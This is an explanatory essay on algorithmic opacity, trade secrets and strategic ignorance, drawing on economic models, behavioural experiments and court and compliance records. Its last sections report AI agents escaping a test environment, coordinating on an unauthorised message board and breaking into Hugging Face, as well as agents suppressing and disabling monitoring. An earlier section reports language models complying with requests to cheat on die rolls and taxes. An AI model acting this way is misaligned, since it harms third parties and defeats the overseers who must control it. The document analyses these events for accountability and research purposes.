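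The simulation treated Prosper's own risk grades as correct, so it measured agreement with the platform, not whether borrowers repaid. The result also depends on the lender raising its bar as if everyone knew the rule and then hiding the rule. A lender that could predict how people would misjudge the rule could allow for their mistakes. If people did not change their applications at all, the lender would not need to raise the bar, and in the Prosper data an ordinary model judging unaltered applications was about as accurate as the published rule. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a case in which secrecy improved accuracy no matter how many decisions people had seen.

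### When publication changes what people do

In that model, padding an application never makes anyone more creditworthy. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) adds the possibility of real improvement. Its model has a firm that hires at a fixed wage and wants only talented applicants, but cannot observe talent. The firm looks instead at education, which makes anyone more productive and which talented people can acquire more easily. It also looks at a trait that is merely more common among the talented, such as wearing glasses.

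Anyone can acquire the trait with almost no effort. While the rule is secret, applicants know that education counts but not which trait does, so they don't change their traits. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone acquires the trait and the firm can no longer learn anything from it. Wang and colleagues therefore assume the outcome that firms fear from transparency.

Publication can still help the firm, because talented applicants can no longer rely on the trait to stand out and may have to study instead. In an invented example that satisfies the model's assumptions, there are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the wage is $100,000. A talented employee produces $150,000 and an untalented one produces nothing, and education adds $40,000 to the output of either. The trait is present in 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the others. The firm's profit depends on which applicants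 find it worthwhile to study, which depends on what education costs each type.

| Who studies if the rule is secret | Who studies if it is public | Profit if secret | Profit if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Only the talented | $1.0m | $4.5m |
| Nobody | Everyone | $1.0m | $1.5m |
| Nobody | Nobody | $1.0m | $0 |
| Only the talented | Only the talented | $4.5m | $4.5m |
| Everyone | Everyone | $3.0m | $1.5m |

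When publication leads only the talented to study, both the firm's predictions and its profit improve. Under secrecy it hires the 50 people with the trait, 10 of whom are untalented, and misses 10 talented people, whereas under publication it hires exactly the 50 talented applicants. When publication leads everyone to study, the firm can no longer tell applicants apart and hires them all, but they are more productive. In this example, the firm would then do better under secrecy if education added less than $35,000.

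If publication does not change who studies, the firm cannot gain from it, and it loses money unless education alone already separates the talented from the rest. Wang and colleagues also find intermediate cases in which some applicants study even under secrecy. In one of these cases, publication is profitable only if education adds still more, and in another it is never profitable. The model gives the conditions for each outcome but no estimate of how common they are in real labour markets.

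Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers transparency, applicants prefer secrecy, and vice versa. For example, when only talented applicants respond to transparency by studying, their chance of getting the job rises from 80% to 100%, but they have to pay for the education and are worse off if it costs more than $20,000. Untalented applicants lose their 20% chance of being hired. Both the firm and applicants can gain from transparency when education is moderately expensive, all applicants study and the firm hires them all.

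### Fraud detection

Fraud detection has no equivalent of education. A thief who learns that a bank blocks a card after three foreign purchases in an hour will stop at two without becoming more honest. This resembles the case in which nobody studies, even if the firm publishes, so publication destroys a useful signal and brings no benefit. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ghalme and colleagues modelled fraud, but the extension is natural.

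Cofone and Strandburg make a similar argument using the example of a criminal gang's hideout. If only members use it, being seen there is a nearly perfect sign of membership. Once the gang learns that the police are watching, it can move or invite outsiders to parties there. An accurate rule can be gamed in this way only when the sign is very closely but incidentally linked to what it indicates. Defenders of secrecy often cite the selection of tax returns for audit and of passengers for security checks, where a similar weakness is plausible.

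Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule that people could game if they knew it is sometimes the best society can do, because an accurate and unbiased rule that nobody could game would be too difficult or expensive to devise. They would still require the organisation to explain why it could not build an equally accurate rule that it could publish. Even justified secrecy can harm honest people, since a customer who does not know what triggers a fraud detector may set it off by accident.

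### Competition over explanations

Suppose that nobody would game or copy anything. Customers might still lose if the law required firms to explain everything, according to the model by Mohammadi and colleagues. Two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. A customer values each firm's offer at

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d,

leaving out a constant that is the same for both firms. Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the cost of an unsatisfying explanation. It depends on how far the firm's method of explaining is from what the customer needs (d), how much such a mismatch matters (t), and how much the firm explains (ξ, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything). The firms first decide whether to explain, then choose quality, then set prices. Explaining costs them nothing and does not reduce accuracy, and every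 customer buys from one of the two.

If both firms explain everything, customers can choose between them only on quality and price. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that letting firms differ in how much they explain helps them avoid price wars and offer more varied products. A price war alone would benefit customers, so full explanation must harm them in some other way. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers* that, according to the researchers, less than full explanation can encourage firms to offer better products.

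The model also predicts which firms would explain if a regulator set a level of explanation but left firms free to ignore it. When customers differ mainly in how much they care about quality, both firms are willing to explain, and doing so changes neither prices nor profits. When customers differ mainly in the explanations they prefer, at most the firm with the better product explains. If the two firms use different methods, it explains only if the regulator sets a high enough level. Above that level, further explanation raises its profit and lowers its rival's. If the methods are similar, one firm's explanations set the two products apart and both firms earn more. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that voluntary explanation often serves society about as well as a mandate.

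This conclusion applies to customers who can shop around, not to an elderly patient whose insurer has stopped paying for nursing care. In the model, explanations make a product more satisfying but never expose a mistake, support an appeal or reveal discrimination. Cofone and Strandburg expect these to be the main benefits of disclosure, and including them could reverse the result.

### Who gains from secrecy

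Secrecy serves the public in a fairly narrow set of cases. People must be able to easily fake what the tool measures without becoming more deserving, they must be unable to work out the rule from its decisions, and the tool must be accurate enough to be worth protecting. Some fraud and security screening probably meets these conditions. An expensive and accurate commercial tool can also justify secrecy towards competitors for as long as the firm needs to recover its investment. Neither case justifies excluding an independent auditor who is bound to confidentiality.

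Secrecy benefits only the firm when it harms people the firm does not need. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a CV-screening tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring and that disadvantaged women. A company with plenty of qualified applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting good ones, but it wastes an interview on each unsuitable candidate who gets through. The hiring model includes a similar case, in which everyone studies with or without secrecy. Secrecy earns the firm an extra $1.5m, but 50 people miss out on a total of $5m in wages. If they would have earned nothing elsewhere, society is $3.5m worse off.

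Secrecy can also leave both sides worse off. For example, a bank may reject reliable borrowers who misjudged its pass mark. The bank may not realise this, because when it hides its rule, it can no longer predict how people will respond. If it finds out and still refuses to publish the rule, fear of gaming cannot be the reason. It may fear copying, but if it also refuses a confidential audit, it is more likely keeping the rule secret to protect itself from lawsuits and fines.

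## Experiments in which people avoid explanations or delegate to machines

A bank may leave its model unexamined because it has worked out that knowing more would lead to larger penalties. The employee who would examine the model may have a more personal reason not to, because she would rather not learn that her work hurts people. Economists and psychologists have studied this reluctance since the 2000s, mostly with games that don't involve AI.

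### Declining to look

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two options that set their own pay and a stranger's. Option A always paid the chooser $6 and option B $5. The stranger's pay depended on which of two games the pair was in.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
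| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

When choosers could see that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74% took option B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger got four more. Other choosers knew only that a coin toss had picked the game, but they could click a button to see the stranger's payoffs for free before choosing. In this second group, only 37% of those whose interests conflicted with the stranger's took option B. About half of these choosers never clicked, and all of those who didn't click took the $6.

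Ignorance gave them a respectable excuse, because for someone who has not looked, either option gives the stranger $3 on average, and taking the extra dollar does no expected harm. Someone who looks can make sure the stranger gets $5 in both games. The "actual information" rule of negligence gives an uninformed firm the same kind of defence. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

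Larson and Capra (2009), who report these percentages in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that the click might affect people's choices because it took effort and delayed the payment. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that did not, and arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share choosing fairly fell from 78% to 22%. Only 54 students took part, half of them as choosers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but larger samples have also shown a drop. In *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. The share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received the information,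 less than half the drop in the original experiment.

Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that the share of participants who avoided information ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that used the same basic game. They also list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some about donations, and say that much of this variation remains unexplained.

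### How much of the ignorance is an excuse

People who avoid information may be protecting their conscience, or they may just be bored. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) separated these motives with a control version in which the larger or smaller payment went to a third person instead of the chooser. Everything else stayed the same, so the chooser had no selfishness to hide. In the first of six studies, 67% avoided the information when their own pay was at stake, and about 54% still avoided it when it was not. A wish to look good therefore accounted for 13 of the 67 points, or 19% of the avoidance. Across the six studies, this share ranged from 14% to 34%.

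Laziness, inattention and confusion probably explain much of the rest. In the usual version of the game, people can skip the information by picking an option. When Exley and Kessler first asked participants outright whether they wanted to see the payoffs, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%.

One test of whether an actor prefers opacity is whether it would turn down a free and complete explanation. These results weaken that test, because about half of the people in the control version turned down free information they had no reason to fear. A refusal is better evidence when people who stand to lose by knowing refuse more often than people who do not.

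### Explanations of an AI's lending decisions

In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI model had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the borrower repaid. Before deciding, they could choose separately whether to see the AI's rating and whether to see an explanation of how the model had reached it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% looked at the rating, but about 45% looked at the explanation.

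Participants with a stake in repayment were more eager than the others to see the rating, but they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Reading the explanation could lead them to give up some of their expected bonus. When it revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal split of the loan.

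When Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. Laziness cannot explain these changes, because the click took the same effort each time. But more than half of the participants who were offered an explanation declined it, and the bonus accounts for only about nine percentage points of that share. As in Exley and Kessler's game, most people who did not look had no evident motive for staying ignorant.

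Ignorance did not protect the loan officers from other people's judgement either. Chan let participants penalise loan officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation, and the participants took away 13.3% of these officers' earnings. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the rating. This counts against the idea that ignorance works as an excuse, and it differs from earlier experiments, cited by Exley and Kessler, in which observers judged selfish people more harshly if those people had known the consequences. One possible reason is that Chan's observers knew the loan officer had declined to look, which customers and regulators usually can't find out about a lender.

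People may also turn down explanations because they underestimate their value. In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness and paid participants to predict repayment accurately. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether that was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the employment gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only after a short tutorial had taken them through the reasoning. A bank whose staff make this mistake will buy too few explanations even if it has nothing to hide.

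### Vague instructions to a machine

People can also profit without feeling responsible by asking a machine for a result and leaving the method to it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard test of honesty. Participants observed ten die rolls in private, reported the results and earned one cent per point. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, about 25 more than honest reports would pay on average. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them, instructing it in one of three ways.

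| Who reports | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | States which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picks one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

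Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules. Telling a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one is an explicit instruction to cheat, so delegating seems to make cheating easier even without any vagueness. The researchers had predicted the further drops in honesty when people gave examples or goals instead, reasoning that these let people cheat without spelling it out. A commander who gives a targeting system a goal but no method could benefit from the same vagueness.

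The size of the last drop, from 50% to 15%, is uncertain because participants chose from different options in each condition. The accuracy end was only one of the dial's seven settings, so anyone who set the dial carelessly would probably have chosen a different one. The main results held with new labels on the dial and a different measure of honesty, but carelessness could still explain part of the drop.

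Participants used vague instructions when they had them, but did not seek them out. In a second study, participants could either report the rolls themselves or delegate the reporting. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whether or not vague instructions were available.

When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both machine and human agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants were not clearly more likely to ask this of machines than of people. A later version of the study used a tax task in which 35% of declared income went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

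The AI models complied with requests to cheat more often than human agents did. Asked to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. In the tax study, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though they lost money by refusing. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, while general reminders about honesty reduced it less. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. If they do, a firm that replaces staff with software loses some of the people who would have refused, and who might later have testified. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating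 to a person.

### Whether the machine takes the blame

Deniability is more useful if other people accept it. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had participants solve logic puzzles and then decide whether a third person's pay should depend on their own score or a substitute's. For some the substitute was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay. Who had done the puzzles made no difference after good results, but after bad results, people who had delegated to the algorithm fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a person. Participants did not seem to expect this, since they delegated to the algorithm no more often than to a person.

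Vague goals may bring a similar benefit. The 2026 study *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* asked people to judge stories in which one party sets a goal of making money and the other decides to pursue it by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed whoever did the hacking more, whether that was the human or the AI.

Other experiments found that involving an AI rather than another human did not reduce the blame people received, and sometimes increased it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, compared people who had acted selfishly after advice from either an AI or a human. Observers punished the two groups equally but considered those who had followed the AI more responsible. Selfish advice led to milder punishment, whether it came from an AI or a human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility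 (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also found that when a team's work ended badly, people held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human.

The difference may lie in what the human still does. In Feier and colleagues' experiment the machine did the whole task, whereas a person who takes an AI's advice or works alongside it is still easy to blame. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies also differ in their tasks and in whether they measured opinions or money. If it is right, a firm that has an employee approve a model's recommendations may direct the blame at that employee, though none of these experiments measured how much blame the employer would escape. Feier and colleagues cite the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for accidents outside their control. The staff who had to follow nH Predict's estimates were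 in a similar position.

### From volunteers to firms

The small stakes are the most obvious objection to these experiments, though perhaps not the most serious. When Exley and Kessler multiplied the payoffs by ten, avoidance was still 73%, although the larger prize was only $6. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) also found that ignorance in a laboratory task predicted ignorance in another moral decision, which is some evidence that avoidance is not specific to one game.

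A company's employees have consciences to protect, though the company itself does not, and it decides how to pay them. A bonus that many lenders would consider ordinary made Chan's loan officers less willing to read explanations. A lender could therefore end up with staff who avoid explanations even though no manager asked them to. The opacity becomes deliberate if managers notice this and keep the bonus because the ignorance suits them.

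Companies also have lawyers, who might foresee the chance to shift blame to a machine. Most participants who had that chance failed to plan for it. But lawyers might equally warn that an obvious refusal to look at explanations will make matters worse, as it did for Chan's loan officers. The experiments don't show which advice a firm would get or follow.

Ignorance is less likely to be innocent when there are records and repeated dealings. A volunteer who skips one screen was probably not paying attention, but a lender that goes without explanations for thousands of loans, after complaints, has had many chances to notice. Large organisations also tend to have procedures that require someone to decide whether to investigate and to sign the decision. In the laboratory, asking people directly to make such a choice reduced avoidance by about two-thirds, so an organisation that remains ignorant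 despite such a procedure deserves more suspicion than a volunteer who didn't click a button.

A harder problem is that vague delegation is not the same as choosing an opaque model. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, the instructions were vague but the machines were predictable. A separate group of participants, shown the example datasets, correctly predicted what each would lead the machine to report. In a related study, people chose an agent by looking at its past reports, and they preferred dishonest ones. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This is closer to how a firm buys software, but the participants knew what behavior they were choosing.

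Chan's loan officers turned down an explanation of a model, but the explanation still existed, and an auditor could have read it afterwards. If a firm picks an unreadable model, no one has that option. None of these experiments asked people to choose between two equally accurate models, only one of which could be explained to an inspector. Chan's lending task could be adapted to offer that choice. Loan officers would choose a model before seeing any borrowers, and the experiment would compare the choices of those paid for repayment with those of officers on a fixed bonus.

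## Court cases and compliance records

A company that withholds an explanation from a criminal court has to give a reason, and often claims that the explanation is a trade secret. Compliance records show whether firms find out and publish what the law requires, which is a less visible choice. The stakes in both settings are much higher than in an experiment with volunteers, but the records seldom include anyone's motive.

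### A secret risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the tool that Rudin compared with three simple rules. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three ten-point scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

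Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check whether the scores were accurate. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treats the tool as a trade secret and does not disclose how the tool weighs the factors. A defense expert testified that even the sentencing judge did not know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. The vote was 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

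Defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and courts had previously ruled that this right was violated when defendants never saw the reports used against them. Loomis had seen his report, which listed 21 questions and their answers. One answer was that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. He could not learn how much the 12 arrests had added to his scores, or whether they should have added so much. The court in his case decided he had had enough opportunity to challenge the result.

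Checking the answers can reveal a clerical error but not a bad formula, and the court had reasons to worry about the formula. Wisconsin had not yet validated COMPAS on its own population. The court also cited an analysis in which Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to get a wrong high-risk rating. The parties also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court upheld the use of gender without establishing which side was right.

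The ruling did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it requires them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges must also receive a written list of cautions, which mentions that the developer has invoked trade secrecy. Loomis's own judge had said after sentencing him that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that the scores had received "little or no weight". A defendant can hardly disprove a judge's claim that the scores made no difference, which is easy to make in hindsight.

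The court did not order Northpointe to disclose the formula, and Wisconsin could go on using the tool. The secrecy disadvantaged defendants and also judges, who now receive a warning that they cannot see how the scores work.

### Trade secrets and protective orders

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler (2018) examined trade secret claims throughout the criminal justice system, from policing to parole, and found that developers often refuse to tell defendants or their lawyers how their tools work. Courts have frequently upheld these refusals. Citing Wexler, the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* names New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington as states where courts denied the defence access to the source code of forensic software. It adds that secrecy can hide a poor product and leave police and prosecutors relying on the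 company's advertising.

Wexler calls a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases harmful, ahistorical and unnecessary. The case for "unnecessary" seems especially strong, because a judge can issue a protective order that lets the defence's expert read the code but forbids the expert to pass it on. A company's response to such an order is therefore a fairly direct test of whether it prefers opacity. The company might still fear a leak, but a defendant is not a competitor, and a company that rejects even a strict order probably has reasons beyond protecting its market. Cofone and Strandburg quote Graves and Katyal's observation that companies have learned to label embarrassing information a trade secret because the label can stall demands for it.

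Courts have taken opposite approaches to TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. In the case of Billy Ray Johnson, human analysts had found the samples largely inconclusive, but TrueAllele linked eight of them to Johnson. Prosecutors won a conviction largely on that evidence, although nobody outside Cybergenetics had examined the source code. In *United States v. Ellis*, by contrast, a court ordered Cybergenetics to disclose its code to the defence because the company's interest in secrecy did not override the defendant's rights. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court also let the defence examine TrueAllele's code, under a protective order.

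Teachers in Houston sued their school district, which used scores from a program called EVAAS in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The vendor, SAS, kept the formula secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not suggest making SAS reveal the formula. If the teachers won, SAS could keep it secret, but the district would have to stop basing dismissals on secret scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

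The Houston approach gives public bodies a reason to buy tools they can explain, and therefore gives vendors a reason to build them. But the constitutional right to due process binds governments, not private companies such as banks or employers. Someone suing a private company usually has to rely on the ordinary power of courts to demand documents. That is how the patients in the UnitedHealth case obtained an order for the company's records on nH Predict.

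### New York's hiring-algorithm law

In all of these disputes, someone already had the explanation. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, deals with firms that may never have looked. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test them for race and sex bias every year. It must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio,

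selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these documents in autumn 2023 as if applying for jobs. Each student spent up to half an hour on each employer.

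| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues do not read these numbers as evidence of mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it uses the tool. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, know about the law, or have found an auditor yet, or it may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because researchers can count the firms that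 comply but not the firms that break the law.

Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported using automated tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply with the law. The students may also have missed some documents, since they did not apply for the jobs and could not see notices sent only to applicants. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

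### Audits that employers kept to themselves

The published audits show suspiciously good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market miss that threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then did not post the audit. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down its report before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to them, and it may have removed the report only because it stopped using the tool.

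The clients who paid for an audit and did not publish it are better evidence of deliberate opacity than the hundreds of employers who published nothing. They already had the results, so the cost of an audit cannot explain their silence, and according to the auditors, the law applied to them. But they saw the results before hiding them, so they were not practising strategic ignorance. The evidence is also second-hand, and the auditors did not name the clients.

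The law gave employers a reason not to publish poor audit results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost far more, and no federal agency had promised to spare employers who published such results. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a suit would cost an employer $20m and that posting a bad audit raised the chance of that loss by three percentage points. Posting the audit would then cost $600,000 on average, so the employer would save money by withholding it even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for a year.

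In fact, it had little reason to expect a fine. When Wright and colleagues published their study, enforcement depended on complaints, and they knew of none. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city agency's enforcement as ineffective. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the agency had found one. Some of the companies that disclosed nothing in the earlier study were therefore probably breaking the law, although a potential violation is not a proven one and the two sets of companies differ.

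Employers can also fail to learn about bias without intending to. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts involved with the law. One described clients who had not collected data on sex or ethnicity because it was sensitive, and who then concluded that their tool could not be biased. Another client had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women. These employers may have been avoiding an unwelcome answer, but they may also have misunderstood the question. Some clients shared little data at first but opened all of it once early results indicated a problem, which suggests that they were not determined to stay ignorant.

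Vendors were a separate obstacle. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendors that make the tools often hold the data an audit needs. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over data and that confidentiality agreements hindered audits. An employer could want an audit and still be unable to get one, which would be accepted opacity on the employer's part. The vendor's conduct is harder to classify, since it may have been protecting its product, its customers' privacy or its reputation.

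### What lawyers advise

Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise employers to break the New York law instead of publishing evidence that someone could use against them. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not document any such advice. The advice would be rational given the figures above. Law firms can also encourage employers to comply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) treats the Comptroller's findings as a warning, and a client who expects stricter enforcement has more reason to commission an audit and post it.

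A third option is to test a system and use legal privilege to keep the results from outsiders. Privilege lets clients keep their communications with lawyers confidential, even from a court. The Next Web's *Researchers were about to solve AI's black box problem* (2019) quotes the lawyer Andrew Burt, who recommended this approach for AI. He pointed to cybersecurity, where legal departments often manage risk assessments and breach responses. Burt argues that clients investigate their risks more thoroughly when they don't fear that the findings will be used against them.

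He may be right, and a firm that finds a fault this way can repair it. In the bank example from the economic models, privilege would lower the penalty for knowing, because a court would have trouble proving what the bank knew. The bank would then risk less by examining its model, but also by doing nothing about what it found, and people harmed by the model would be no better able to show why. Privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, so a court could still ask for the hiring statistics even if it could not read the lawyer's analysis of them.

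### The Hugging Face break-in

A reasoning model creates a kind of evidence that COMPAS did not, because it writes down some of its reasons as it works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

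Afterwards, OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining what the agents had done and written, including their reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised. A record of network traffic could have shown which servers the agents entered, but their reasoning was a much better guide to why they entered them.

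The agents' reasoning also differed in ways that could matter to a court. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that declined to take part. It had worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, and it described this as malicious. This suggests that the danger was recognisable at the time from information inside the system. Someone suing the developer could argue that a monitor reading the same text should have raised the alarm. Written reasoning can be incomplete, though, so such a passage is evidence of an agent's reasons but not conclusive proof of them.

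OpenAI controlled the investigators' access. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed no further information important to its conclusions. A reader in the same discussion objected that the terms were still extremely restrictive and asked for independence like that of American transport accident investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and trace how the agents' reasoning evolved, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators can do any of this only if the developer keeps the reasoning.

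### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's position that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

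That law closes part of the gap that Bathaee described. A developer in California can no longer avoid liability simply because its model acted on its own. But LASST also accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, and ruling out that defence does not prove what OpenAI knew. The agents' reasoning could show what they were doing, but whether anyone at OpenAI knew, or should have known, depends more on the monitoring records and who read them.

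California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's case also drew on two of OpenAI's own publications. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

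OpenAI cites its openness in its defence. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta, in effect, replies that OpenAI disclosed too little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he alleges OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe all the incidents in detail. Bonta also says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

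A cautious company lawyer could read the state's complaint as a reason to publish less, since it draws on OpenAI's published findings, but also as a reason to hand over more, since it includes OpenAI's alleged refusals. These are still allegations, and no court has decided how much weight to give either kind of evidence.

### Whether readable reasoning helps the developer

Readable reasoning makes harm easier to prove, but it can also help a developer prevent that harm. To compare the two effects using invented numbers, suppose a serious incident would cost a developer $100m in damages if the victims proved their case.

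| What the developer does | Chance of an incident | Chance of proof | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the reasoning and monitors it | 2% | 80% | $1.6m |
| Keeps the reasoning but reads it only after an incident | 10% | 80% | $8m |
| Keeps no reasoning | 10% | 40% | $4m |

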